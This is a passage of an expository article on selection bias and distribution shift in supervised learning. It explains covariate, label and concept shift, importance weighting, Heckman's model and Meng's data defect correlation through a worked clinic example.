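# Covariate shift, selection bias and the distance between learning problems

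## What is a supervised learning problem, and when is its training sample biased?

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that builds a rule for predicting a response from an input, using past cases where both are known. A bank might use old loan applications and records of who repaid, and a hospital might use test results and the diagnoses that followed. People then apply the rule to new cases whose response they do not yet know. The standard theory assumes that the old and new cases come from the same source, but often they do not. Statisticians have long studied such mismatches, including selection bias, where the way cases enter the sample favours some over others, and covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the response given the input behaves as before.

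The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program used at hundreds of US hospitals, alerts clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis. Its maker reported an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) describes an outside study that measured an AUC of 0.63 on data from Michigan Medicine. A follow-up analysis suggested that differences between patients may explain the gap, since hospitals vary in how sepsis presents and in what other illnesses their patients have.

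### The five parts of a problem

Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2025), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, define a supervised learning problem as a list of five things, P = (X, Y, η, ℓ, H):

- X, the input space: everything a predictor may use about a case.
- Y, the response space: the possible answers.
- η, the joint law: a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), which fixes how often each combination of input and response turns up.
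- ℓ, the loss function: a non-negative number ℓ(y′, y), the cost of predicting y′ when the response is y.
- H, the predictor class: the functions from X to Y among which learning has to choose.

The first example Mémoli and colleagues give is a college that wants to use school grades and an admissions-test score to predict whether a student will graduate. Here X is the plane of grade and score pairs, Y has two elements, the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, and H contains only the rules that divide the plane with a straight line and predict graduation on one side of it. Linear regression has the same five components, with the real numbers as Y, the squared difference as ℓ and the affine functions as H. Models that output a probability instead of an answer do not quite fit, though Mémoli and colleagues note that adding a sixth component, a space of decisions, would include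 them.

A much smaller example shows all the parts of a learning problem. Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether a patient has a certain disease, knowing only whether the patient is younger (x = 0) or older (x = 1). Half of its patients are younger. The disease (y = 1) has probability 0.2 among younger patients and 0.9 among older ones. These figures determine the joint distribution: a random patient is younger and well with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, younger and ill with probability 0.10, older and well with probability 0.05, and older and ill with probability 0.45. The loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

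With two possible inputs and two possible answers, there are only four predictors. Always-0 predicts no disease for everyone, and always-1 predicts disease for everyone. Predict-x predicts disease only for the older patients, and predict-the-opposite-of-x predicts it only for the younger patients. The class H contains all four.

The risk of a predictor is its expected loss under a stated law:

R_P(h) = ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) η(dx × dy)

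The definition of a problem requires this number to be finite for every h in H. In a finite problem the integral is just a sum. Go through the possible kinds of patient, multiply the probability of each by the loss the predictor incurs there, and add up. Always-0 is right about everyone who is well and wrong about everyone who is ill, so its risk is

0.40 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.55.

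Under the 0-1 loss, in other words, risk is the probability of a mistake.

The constrained Bayes risk, B(P) = inf R_P(h) over h in H, is the lowest risk that predictors in H can reach or, if H is infinite, perhaps only approach. In the clinic example, predict-x is wrong only for younger patients who are ill and older patients who are well, so its risk is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and no predictor in H does better. The risk is called constrained because it depends on H. If H contained only the two constant predictors, B(P) would rise to 0.45 for the same patients. The classical Bayes risk takes the infimum over all measurable functions. Here the four predictors in H are all the possible functions of age group, so the two risks are equal, and no rule that uses only the age group can have a risk below 0.15.

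### Learning from a file of cases

Mémoli and colleagues stress that a problem does not include a method for choosing a predictor. The method has to cope with the fact that nobody observes η. What the clinic has is a file of n past cases. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, a paper from AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes the usual way out, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation: compute each predictor's average loss over the file,

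(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and pick the predictor with the smallest average. Whether this is any good depends on two things. The risk of the chosen predictor should approach the lowest in the class as the file grows, and it should do so reasonably fast. Vapnik's answer to the first is that the method works in this sense exactly when the averages converge to the risks uniformly, for every predictor in H at once.

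In Vapnik's set-up, a generator draws inputs from a fixed, unknown distribution, and a supervisor assigns each input a response drawn from a fixed, unknown conditional distribution. The training sample comes from this pair of distributions, and the risk is the expected loss under the same pair. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the formal justifications of empirical risk minimisation depend crucially on this agreement. We therefore distinguish the target law η, the joint distribution of inputs and responses on which people will use the predictor, from the training law η′, the joint distribution from which the training sample comes.

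Suppose the clinic's database includes a younger patient's visit with probability 0.8 and an older patient's with probability 0.2, perhaps because doctors see many of the older patients at home and keep those notes on paper. These chances of entering the sample are called selection probabilities. Out of every 100 patients, the 50 younger ones leave 40 records and the 50 older ones leave 10, so the database is 80% younger patients, compared with 50% in the population. Because recording depends on age alone, the share of patients on file who are ill is still 20% among the younger and 90% among the older. In Vapnik's terms, the clinic has changed the generator but not the supervisor.

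Multiplying out again gives the training law: 0.64 younger and well, 0.16 younger and ill, 0.02 older and well, and 0.18 older and ill. Always-0 still errs on exactly the ill patients, so its error is now 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34, compared with 0.55 under the target law. The same calculation for the other predictors completes the table.

| Predictor | Target risk | Training risk |
|---|---|---|
| always-0 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
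| always-1 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| predict-x | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| predict-the-opposite-of-x | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The constrained Bayes risk moves too, from 0.15 under the target law to 0.18 under the training law.

Real datasets can be biased in much the same way. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* lists the under-representation of frail or cognitively impaired older adults among the weaknesses of AI models for medication safety. Surveys have the same problem when some people are more willing to answer than others. Sahoo and colleagues cite a finding that the Household Pulse Survey, a large online survey in the United States, gave implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression during the pandemic compared with a telephone survey. The researchers behind that finding suspected that respondents differed from the general population partly in unmeasured psychological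 traits. In online surveys of vaccine uptake, people without a college education were underrepresented by at least twenty percentage points.

The mismatch can even arise within a single table of data. If the chance that a value is missing depends on the other entries in its row, the rows that have the value follow a different distribution from the rows that lack it. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, show that many leading methods for filling in missing values train on the rows that have the value without accounting for this difference.

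### Bad luck and bad sampling

A training sample can also misrepresent the target distribution by chance. If we draw 100 patients at random from the clinic's whole population, 60 or more of them will be younger about one time in 35. This sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

How fast it shrinks is a short calculation. Take a single predictor and n independent cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, gives the chance that the average loss misses the risk by more than ε: at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With four predictors, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most four times as large, or 8·exp(−2nε²), a step that goes by the name of the union bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, sets out this argument for any finite class. Put the last expression equal to 0.05 and solve for ε, and the result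 is

ε = √(ln 160 / 2n).

With probability at least 95%, all four averages lie within 0.16 of the corresponding risks when n is 100, within 0.016 when n is 10,000, and within 0.0016 when n is a million. The bound is somewhat loose for a class this small, but the typical error does shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as much data.

These are the risks under whatever distribution the cases were drawn from. The same inequality applies to the clinic's biased database, so its averages converge to the values in the right-hand column of the table above. With a million records, the estimated risk of always-0 would be within 0.0016 of 0.34, but its risk on the clinic's actual patients is 0.55, about 0.21 higher. A hundred patients drawn at random from the clinic would typically give an estimate within about 0.05 of 0.55, so they would be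 more useful than the million records for judging always-0. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) makes the general point that a large training set does not by itself solve problems of representativeness.

Mémoli and colleagues prove a similar result for whole problems. They replace η in a problem with the empirical law of n independent cases from η, which gives each case probability 1/n. Under some conditions (among them a compact response space, a continuous loss and a predictor class that is not too rich), the resulting "empirical problem" converges to the original with probability 1 in the Risk distance, their measure of how far apart two problems are. They leave the rate of convergence as an open question. The theorem still holds for the clinic's database, but the limit is P′ = (X, Y, η′, ℓ, H), which differs from the problem the clinic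 wanted to solve only in its law.

A training sample is biased when the procedure that produced it has a training law different from the target law. The composition of a single file does not determine whether the sample is biased. A lopsided procedure can by luck yield a balanced file, and a fair one can yield 80 younger patients out of 100, although the probability of 80 or more is below one in a billion.

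### Density and weight

Two functions describe, case by case, how the training law differs from the target law. The sampling density g = dη′/dη is above 1 for cases the sample over-represents relative to the target and below 1 for cases it under-represents. In a finite problem, g is a ratio of probabilities. Younger patients make up 0.8 of the database and 0.5 of the population, so g = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for them. For older patients, g = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The importance weight w = dη/dη′ is the inverse ratio, 0.625 for younger patients and 2.5 for older patients.

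| Patient | Target law | Training law | Sampling density g | Importance weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| younger, well | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.625 |
| younger, ill | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.625 |
| older, well | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| older, ill | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) derives the weight directly from the selection probabilities. By Bayes' rule, a case's probability under the training distribution equals its probability under the target distribution times its own chance of selection, divided by the overall chance of selection. The weight is therefore the overall chance of selection divided by the case's own chance. The clinic records half of all its patients (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), so the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, as before.

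The weight turns an average over the training law into an average over the target law. For example, the training risk of always-0 is 0.16 + 0.18, where the first term comes from the younger ill and the second from the older ill. Multiplying each term by its weight gives 0.625 × 0.16 + 2.5 × 0.18 = 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, which is the target risk. This requires every kind of case in the target law to have some chance of entering the sample, as Cortes and colleagues assume. If the clinic had recorded no older patients, g would be 0 for them and no finite weight would exist.

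The clinic's densities and weights were easy to work out because the example specifies both laws. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, call it unrealistic to assume that the analyst knows the weights, since the target law is generally unknown. Sometimes even the make-up of the sample is unknown. According to *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, studies of the AI-enabled medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found no report of the participants' ages for 81.6% of the devices. Without the ages, nobody can compute a sampling density by age.

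## How are selection bias and distribution shift defined, and how do they relate?

A sampling density describes how the training distribution differs from the target distribution, but not what caused the difference. Some authors start with a rule by which cases enter a sample and work out what kind of sample results. Others classify the ways in which two joint distributions can differ. "Selection bias" is mostly the first group's term and "covariate shift" the second's. The two descriptions are nearly interchangeable, though authors use the terms in several incompatible ways.

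### A chance of entry for every case

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) describes each case by an input x, a response y and an indicator S, which equals 1 if the case enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The learner sees only the cases with S = 1. The selection probability s(x, y) is the chance that S = 1 given x and y. In the clinic, it is 0.8 for younger patients and 0.2 for older ones, whether or not they are ill.

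The training law follows from the same use of Bayes' rule that gave the importance weights. A random patient is of the kind (x, y) and also enters the database with probability s(x, y) η(x, y), and dividing by the average selection probability E[s] gives the law of the recorded cases:

η′(x, y) = s(x, y) η(x, y) / E[s].

The sampling density is therefore g = s / E[s].

Amos Storkey omits the divisor E[s] from the corresponding equation in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) also omit it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and conclude that the importance weight of a case is 1/s. For the clinic, this gives weights of 1.25 and 5 instead of the correct 0.625 and 2.5. The reweighted risk of always-0 is then 1.25 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.18 = 1.10, but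 a probability of error cannot exceed 1. The omission does not change how predictors rank, since it multiplies every risk by the same factor, 1/E[s] = 2.

Zadrozny distinguishes four cases by what s depends on:

1. On nothing. If the clinic recorded every patient with probability 0.5, the database would be a smaller random sample of the population and E[s] would cancel s exactly.
2. On x only, as in the clinic's actual database.
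3. On y only. A common instance is deliberate: when one class is rare, people often throw away most of the common class before training.
4. On both x and y.

Most of these cases already had names in statistics, where Donald Rubin introduced the standard terms for missing data. Zadrozny matches the first case with "missing completely at random", the second with "missing at random" and the fourth with "not missing at random". The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because such values may be missing for a systematic reason. As Shannon and colleagues define it, the chance that a value is missing may depend only on the values that remain visible. For example, a list of all the clinic's patients might give everyone's age but the diagnosis only for those on file. If the chance of being on file depends only on age, the diagnoses are missing at random, because every age is visible.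 If it depends on the diagnosis, they are not, because it then depends on the missing values themselves. By this definition the third case is not missing at random either, although Zadrozny's footnote gives it no name and Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it "missing at random-class".

### From selection to shift

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues use "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. A joint distribution factors as η(x) η(y | x) or as η(y) η(x | y), and in the common kinds of shift one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

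- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, and the distribution of the response given the input does not.
- Label shift, also known as prior probability shift or target shift: the distribution of responses changes, and the distribution of inputs given the response does not.
- Concept shift: the distribution of the response given the input changes, and the distribution of inputs does not.

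Selection that depends only on x does not change the distribution of the response given the input. For an input x with s(x) > 0, the probability of response y among recorded cases is s(x) η(x, y) divided by the sum of s(x) η(x, y′) over all responses y′. The factor s(x) cancels, leaving η(y | x). The recorded inputs have the distribution s(x) η(x) / E[s], which differs from η(x) unless s is constant. Covariate shift is this change in the input distribution while the response given the input stays the same, and the clinic's age-based recording is an example.

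Selection on y alone gives label shift by the same argument with x and y exchanged. Suppose the clinic kept the records of every ill patient and a random quarter of the well ones. Younger patients would still make up 18% of the ill and 89% of the well. But the disease rate on file among the younger would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, because the records would include equal numbers of ill and well younger patients, each 0.10 of all the clinic's patients. Among the older it would rise from 0.9 to 0.97. Label shift therefore normally changes the distribution of y given x as well, although its definition mentions only what stays fixed, the distribution of x given y.

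There is a compact rule for how far it changes. For a response with two values, write the disease rate as odds, the ill divided by the well. Selection multiplies the odds at each input by

r(x) = s(x, 1) / s(x, 0),

the chance of entry for an ill case over the chance for a well one. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, derive this for logistic regression, a model in which the logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the inputs. There selection adds log r(x) to the true formula. If r is the same for every input, only the constant term moves. This is the situation in a population-based case-control study, where researchers deliberately gather ill people at a higher rate than well ones. In the example just given r is 4 for both age groups. The odds of disease are 0.25 among the younger and 9 among the older,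 so the older have 36 times the odds of the younger, and on file they still do (36 against 1).

### When the response decides who is on file

Now suppose that the disease keeps older patients at home. The clinic only records patients who come in, so it records an older patient with probability 0.05 if they are ill and 0.9 if they are well. It still records younger patients with probability 0.8. Of every 1,000 older patients, 900 are ill and 100 are well, and the clinic records 45 of the ill and 90 of the well. The disease rate among the 135 older patients in the database is therefore one third, while the true rate is 0.9.

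The odds rule gives the same answer, since 9 × 0.05/0.9 = 0.5, and odds of 0.5 are a probability of one third. Here r is 1 for the younger and 1/18 for the older. Because r varies with the input, the error is not confined to the constant term. On file, the older have only twice the odds of the younger.

The clinic does not look at the diagnosis when deciding whether to keep a record. Selection depends on y only through being housebound, a variable missing from x. Kundu and colleagues include this pattern in one of their causal diagrams, where the disease affects another factor that affects selection. Zadrozny advises including in x every variable that affects selection, even one with no direct bearing on the response. In her example of predicting a treatment's side effects, these are the variables doctors considered when choosing whom to treat. If the clinic knew who was housebound, and recording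 depended on nothing else, adding that variable to x would turn the fourth case into the second. Zadrozny acknowledges that such variables may be unavailable, or that selection may depend on y itself, but argues that the second case is still more realistic than the usual assumption of no bias.

The clinic cannot tell from the file that this has happened, because one third is an ordinary disease rate and a million more records collected the same way would give about the same figure. Suppose the clinic knows from its patient list that 13.5% of its older patients are on file. Then 4.5% of all older patients are known to be ill, 9% are known to be well, and the remaining 86.5% could be either, so the true rate could lie anywhere between 4.5% and 91%. Matthias Hein, in his chapter of the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, credits this reasoning, known as partial identification, to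 Manski and Horowitz. An interval this wide is of little use to the clinic, but narrowing it would require an assumption about the patients who are not on file.

Selection on both x and y can also produce pure concept shift. Suppose older patients are selected as before, so that 13.5% of them are in the database, but younger patients' chance of entry falls from 0.8 to 0.135. Half the patients in the database are then younger, as in the population, and the database differs from the population only in the disease rate among older patients. The four cases correspond to the shifts as follows.

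| s depends on | Missing-data term | What selection leaves intact | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | missing completely at random | the whole law | none |
| x only | missing at random | response given input | covariate shift |
| y only | not missing at random | input given response | label shift |
| x and y | not missing at random | nothing in general | concept shift, or a mixture of shifts |

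Which shift a sample has also depends on the target population. Shannon and colleagues show that filling the gaps in one column of a table, when values are missing at random, is itself a covariate shift problem, with that column as the response and the observed entries as inputs. The target is the rows where that column is missing. If the clinic with the age-based recording rule wanted to predict the diagnoses of its unrecorded patients, its target population would be 20% younger and 80% older patients. The weights would then be 0.25 for younger patients and 4 for older ones, compared with 0.625 and 2.5 when the target is the whole population.

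### Which training laws can selection produce?

A given training law could have come from the target by selection if and only if the sampling density has an upper bound.

Suppose that g never exceeds some number M. Let each case drawn from the target law enter the sample with probability s = g/M, which lies between 0 and 1 as a probability must. The average of g under the target law is 1, because g is the density of a probability law, so E[s] = 1/M. The law of the selected cases is then

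s η / E[s] = (g/M) η × M = g η = η′.

So selection reproduces the training law exactly. Simulation programs use the same method, called rejection sampling. Conversely, if η′ comes from selection with a positive average rate, then g = s / E[s] is at most 1 / E[s], because s is at most 1. A bounded density is therefore necessary and sufficient for η′ to come from such selection. Hein states the result in this form and calls it the selection condition.

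Any number larger than the smallest bound also works as M and gives a proportionally smaller s, so the training law determines s only up to a scale factor. The clinic's database, whose largest density is 1.6, could have come from recording all of the younger patients and a quarter of the older ones, which takes in 62.5% of the population. Recording them with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, as the clinic does, or 0.08 and 0.02, which takes in 5% of the population, would give the same proportions in the database. The file alone is therefore enough to find only an upper limit on the share of the population it could contain, not how many people it leaves out.

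In a finite problem, the condition holds when every kind of case in the training distribution has positive probability in the population. All four kinds of patient have positive probability in the clinic's population, so selection can produce any training distribution over them. The most extreme is a file of only older, well patients, who make up 5% of the population. Its density relative to the population is 1/0.05 = 20, so selection can keep at most 5% of the population.

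Selection can fail to produce a covariate shift in more cases when the input space is infinite. Hein's example is two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. Suppose the variance is 1 and the mean is 0 for the target inputs and 1 for the training inputs. The density of the training distribution relative to the target is then exp(x − ½), which grows without limit as x increases, so no selection rule with a positive average rate turns the target distribution into the training one. This is why Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that every selection on x can count as covariate shift while some covariate shifts cannot come from selection. Selection can still come close. The density reaches 90 only at x = 5, and about 0.003% of the training distribution lies beyond that point. If we cap the density at 90 and select accordingly, we keep about one case in 90 and get a distribution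 that differs from the intended one by less than 0.0001 in the probability of any event. A lower average selection rate makes the match arbitrarily close.

Selection cannot add cases to the training data that the target never contains. If the clinic treats only adults but its file includes children, no rule for leaving out adults explains the children. Changes of measurement often introduce such cases. Storkey's chapter opens with a company that developed pattern recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for others, which may take pictures that the original cameras never would. Hein regards extra cases as harmless in principle, since the learner can discard them. He considers it much worse for the training data to lack some kinds of target case. Selection easily causes this by giving those cases no chance of entry, and without further assumptions there is then no basis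 for predicting them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this censorship, and give the example of a bank whose credit model rejects certain applicants outright, so the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

The equivalence is between probability distributions, and different processes can produce the same distribution. If the clinic recorded older patients without regard to illness but used a test that missed 63% of cases among them, one third of the older patients on file would again be marked as ill. Selection on the response and a faulty test would produce the same distribution of records, but correcting the first requires finding the missing patients, while correcting the second requires retesting those on file.

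### One term, several meanings

Zadrozny and Storkey define "sample selection bias" in opposite ways. Zadrozny reserves the term for the second of her four cases, where selection depends on x only. Storkey applies it to selection that depends on y, and says that without this dependence "there is no bias" and the problem becomes simple covariate shift. He also wrongly describes her paper as treating selection on y alone. Hein, in the same book as Storkey's chapter, uses the term for all the cases together. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define it as a difference between the selection probabilities given x at training and at test. Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist that selection bias is a cause of shift and not a kind of shift, which seems the clearest way to distinguish the two.

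"Covariate shift" has a more settled meaning, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a definition in the literature under which the distribution of the response given the input changes. Most people would call that concept shift. Their closing summary mistakenly defines prior probability shift by a constant distribution of the response given the input, whereas the body of the paper correctly uses a constant distribution of inputs given the response.

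Researchers also disagree about whether the definitions should depend on causes. For Moreno-Torres and colleagues, covariate shift can occur only if the inputs cause the response, and prior probability shift only if the response causes the inputs. Many others, including Kimura and Hino, define both by the distributions alone. The causal definition is useful when the population itself changes, not just the sample. If an epidemic makes a disease more common, for example, the distribution of symptoms given the disease may stay the same while the probability of the disease given the symptoms changes. The causal direction suggests which factor of the joint distribution is likely to stay the same. Selection on x doesn't require this distinction, because s(x) cancels whether x is a cause of the response, such as age, or an effect, such as a symptom.

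Part of the confusion comes from different aims. Zadrozny explains that econometricians usually assume the fourth case because they want the true coefficients of an equation for y, so they leave out of x any variable that affects only the selection. Someone who only wants good predictions can include that variable.

### Heckman's two equations

The best-known treatment of the fourth case comes from economics. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to the labour supply of women. An economist who wants to explain wages sees them only for women who work, and the decision to work depends partly on the wage on offer. The model has one equation for the response and another for entry into the sample:

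y = β₁·x₁ + u₁

z = β₂·x₂ + u₂, with y on record only if z ≥ 0.

Here y is the wage, and z can stand for the wage offered minus the lowest wage the woman would accept. The economist sees only whether z is positive, so the scale of z is arbitrary and we can give u₂ a variance of 1. The error terms u₁ and u₂ are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, and u₁ has standard deviation σ.

For a woman on record, u₂ is at least −β₂·x₂. If the errors are correlated, this carries information about u₁, whose average is no longer zero. A standard property of the normal distribution gives the average response among the recorded cases:

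E[y | x₁, x₂, on record] = β₁·x₁ + ρσ λ(β₂·x₂), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t),

with φ the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The function λ is small where entry is nearly certain and large where it is rare. It is about 0.05 when the chance of entry is 98%, 0.80 when the chance is a half, and 2.4 when it is 2%. A regression of y on x₁ in the selected sample leaves this last term out. Heckman's title refers to that omission, since leaving out a relevant variable is the textbook specification error. It can also make irrelevant variables look relevant. If having children affects whether a woman works but not what she could earn, children will still appear to predict wages among the women who work, because they are correlated with λ.

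The correction first uses data on everyone to model who enters the sample, then computes λ for each recorded case. It then adds λ as an extra variable to an ordinary regression.

In the terms of the selection model, Heckman's equations amount to a particular formula for the selection probability:

s(x, y) = Φ( [β₂·x₂ + ρ(y − β₁·x₁)/σ] / √(1 − ρ²) ),

where x contains both x₁ and x₂. If ρ is zero the response drops out of the formula, and we are back to selection on x and covariate shift. Otherwise the result depends on a good deal that the data may not support. Both equations must be linear, the errors must be jointly normal and independent of the inputs, and the analyst must know x₂ for the people who are not on record. Moreno-Torres and colleagues pass on a further warning, from Little and Rubin, that in many cases the method needs strong predictors of selection in x₂ that are absent from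 x₁. Without them λ is just a curve in the same variables, often not far from a straight line, and the regression can hardly tell the two apart. The model also does not apply directly to a response with two values such as the clinic's diagnosis.

### Several samples with known rules

Heckman's model has one sample and an unknown selection rule. In 1985 the statistician Vardi, in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, considered the reverse situation, with several samples, each biased in its own way by a rule that the analyst knows. Laforgue and Clémençon build their theory of learning from biased samples on this model. Sample k comes from a law η_k with

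dη_k/dη = ω_k/Ω_k.

The biasing function ω_k corresponds to s, and Ω_k is its average under the target law. The analyst knows every ω_k but not the Ω_k, which depend on the target law.

The values of ω_k need not be probabilities. Storkey's example is measuring speeds at a fixed point on a motorway, where fast cars are more likely to pass than slow ones, so ω(v) is the speed v. If half the cars on the road travel at 60 km/h and half at 120, two thirds of those that pass are fast, and the average speed measured there is 100 km/h, while the true average is 90. This is an instance of length-biased sampling, which Gill, Vardi and Wellner (1988) list as an application in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, along with case-control and stratified sampling.

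No single sample has to cover the whole target. Suppose there are three files on the clinic's patients. The first contains only younger patients, the second contains only ill patients, of all ages, and the third contains only older patients. Each is a random sample of its group, so each ω_k is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. The first file has four well patients for every ill one, the second has 4.5 older patients for every younger one, and the third has nine ill patients for every well one. If the younger ill patients count as 1 unit, the younger well patients come to 4, the older ill to 4.5 and the older well to 0.5. Dividing by the total of 10 gives shares of 0.10, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.05, which is the target law.

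Without the register, the other two files would still cover everyone and give the correct disease rate for each age group, but nothing would link the groups, so the share of younger patients in the population could not be determined. Laforgue and Clémençon state the two requirements in general form. Every kind of case in the target must have a chance of entering at least one sample. And if we draw a graph with a point for each sample and a line between any two whose overlap is not negligible, the graph must be connected. Vardi had given a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique best estimate of the target distribution to exist, which can also be checked on a graph.

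Larger problems require solving a system of equations. If a fraction λ_k of the pooled cases comes from sample k, the pool has density Σ λ_k ω_k/Ω_k relative to the target, so dividing by this density recovers the target law. Each unknown Ω_k must equal the average of its ω_k under the recovered law. This gives one equation per sample, and together the equations determine the Ω_k up to a common factor, which cancels when the recovered probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. In the example, the solution is 0.5 for the younger, 0.55 for the ill and 0.5 for the older, which are the actual shares of the three groups.

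The method handles selection on the response as easily as selection on the input, as the register of the ill shows, and it does not assume normal errors. However, it requires the biasing functions to be known. Laforgue and Clémençon argue that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the bias arises, and that people often have this knowledge, for instance about which kinds of person tend to answer a questionnaire. They leave open how well their guarantees hold when that knowledge is only approximate.

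## How much does biased sampling change the measured risk of a predictor?

The clinic's age-based recording lowers the measured risk of always-0 from 0.55 to 0.34 but raises the measured risk of predict-x only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.18. A short identity gives the exact change for any fixed predictor and any loss.

### The change in risk is a covariance

Write L for the loss ℓ(h(x), y) of a predictor h on a random case. The target risk is E[L], the average of L under the target law. The training risk is E[gL], where the average still runs over the target law but the sampling density g counts each case more or less heavily. Since E[g] = 1, we can insert it without changing anything:

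R_η′(h) − R_η(h) = E[gL] − E[L] = E[gL] − E[g]·E[L] = Cov(g, L).

A biased sample makes a predictor look worse when it over-represents the cases the predictor gets wrong, and better when it under-represents them. If the density ratio g is uncorrelated with the loss L, the measured risk is right, however biased the sample is. This requires only that g exists, so the training data can't include cases that could never occur in the target.

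For always-0, E[gL] = 1.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.34, and the covariance is 0.34 − 0.55 = −0.21. For predict-x, E[gL] = 1.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.18, and the covariance is 0.18 − 0.15 = +0.03.

The clinic's recording depends only on age, so the bias affects a predictor's measured risk only through how often the predictor errs in each age group. The share of younger patients rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the risk changes by 0.3 times the difference between the two error rates. That difference is seven times as large for always-0 as for predict-x, so the same bias distorts the risk of always-0 seven times as much.

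| Predictor | Error rate, younger | Error rate, older | Difference | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.21 |
| always-1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.7 | +0.21 |
| predict-x | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| predict-the-opposite-of-x | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.03 |

Predict-the-opposite-of-x is the worst of the four predictors, but its risk changes as little as predict-x's because it is about equally bad in both groups. Accuracy therefore does not explain why predict-x's risk changes so little.

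When selection also depends on the response, the error rates within a group change too. In the earlier example where the disease keeps older patients at home, predict-x is wrong for 10% of older patients in the population but for two thirds of those on file. Its measured risk is 0.27, which is off by 0.12, about four times the error when recording depends on age alone.

### Meng's identity for a single file

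The covariance identity compares two probability laws. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a version for one actual file drawn from one actual population. Take N people, each with some number G, such as 1 for a Trump voter and 0 for anyone else. Let R be 1 for the n people on file and 0 for the rest, and let f = n/N be the recorded fraction. The average of G on file is the average of RG over all N people divided by f, so

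average on file − average in population = (E[RG] − E[R]·E[G]) / f = Cov(R, G) / f.

Here E and Cov treat every person in the population equally. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 for a fraction f of people and 0 for the others has standard deviation √(f(1−f)). Hence

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between R and G across the population and σ is the standard deviation of G. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and reads the three factors as data quality, data quantity and the difficulty of the problem. The identity is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how people came to be on file. The ratio R/f plays the part that g played before. It averages 1 over the population, and it equals 1/f for people on file and 0 for everyone else. One difference is that Meng's error includes the luck of the particular draw.

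Meng writes about population averages such as vote shares and leaves individual predictions to a sequel. Using a predictor's loss as G goes beyond the paper but needs no new mathematics, because the loss is also one number per person. The identity still holds for a predictor fitted to the same data, although ρ then reflects overfitting as well as selection.

The clinic records half its patients, so the middle factor is √(0.5/0.5) = 1. Always-0 errs on 55% of patients, so its loss has standard deviation √(0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.50. Patients who are both ill and on file make up 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.17 of the population, compared with 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 if illness and recording were unrelated. The covariance between illness and recording is therefore 0.17 − 0.275 = −0.105, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives ρ = −0.42. The product −0.42 × 1 × 0.50 equals the error of −0.21 found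 earlier. For predict-x, ρ is 0.084 and σ is 0.36. The error for always-0 is seven times as large in magnitude because its correlation is five times as large and its loss has about 1.4 times the standard deviation.

The three factors do not vary independently. If the clinic cut both of its recording probabilities tenfold, always-0 would still have a measured risk of 0.34, and so the same error. But the recorded fraction would be 0.05 and the middle factor would be √19 ≈ 4.4, so ρ would have to be about −0.10 instead of −0.42.

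### The law of large populations

Under simple random sampling, where every group of n people is equally likely to be the sample, ρ is zero on average and its square averages 1/(N−1), so its typical size is around 1/√N. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes this as the formal sense in which a probability design reduces the correlation. For the 231 million eligible US voters in 2016, the typical size of ρ is below 0.0001.

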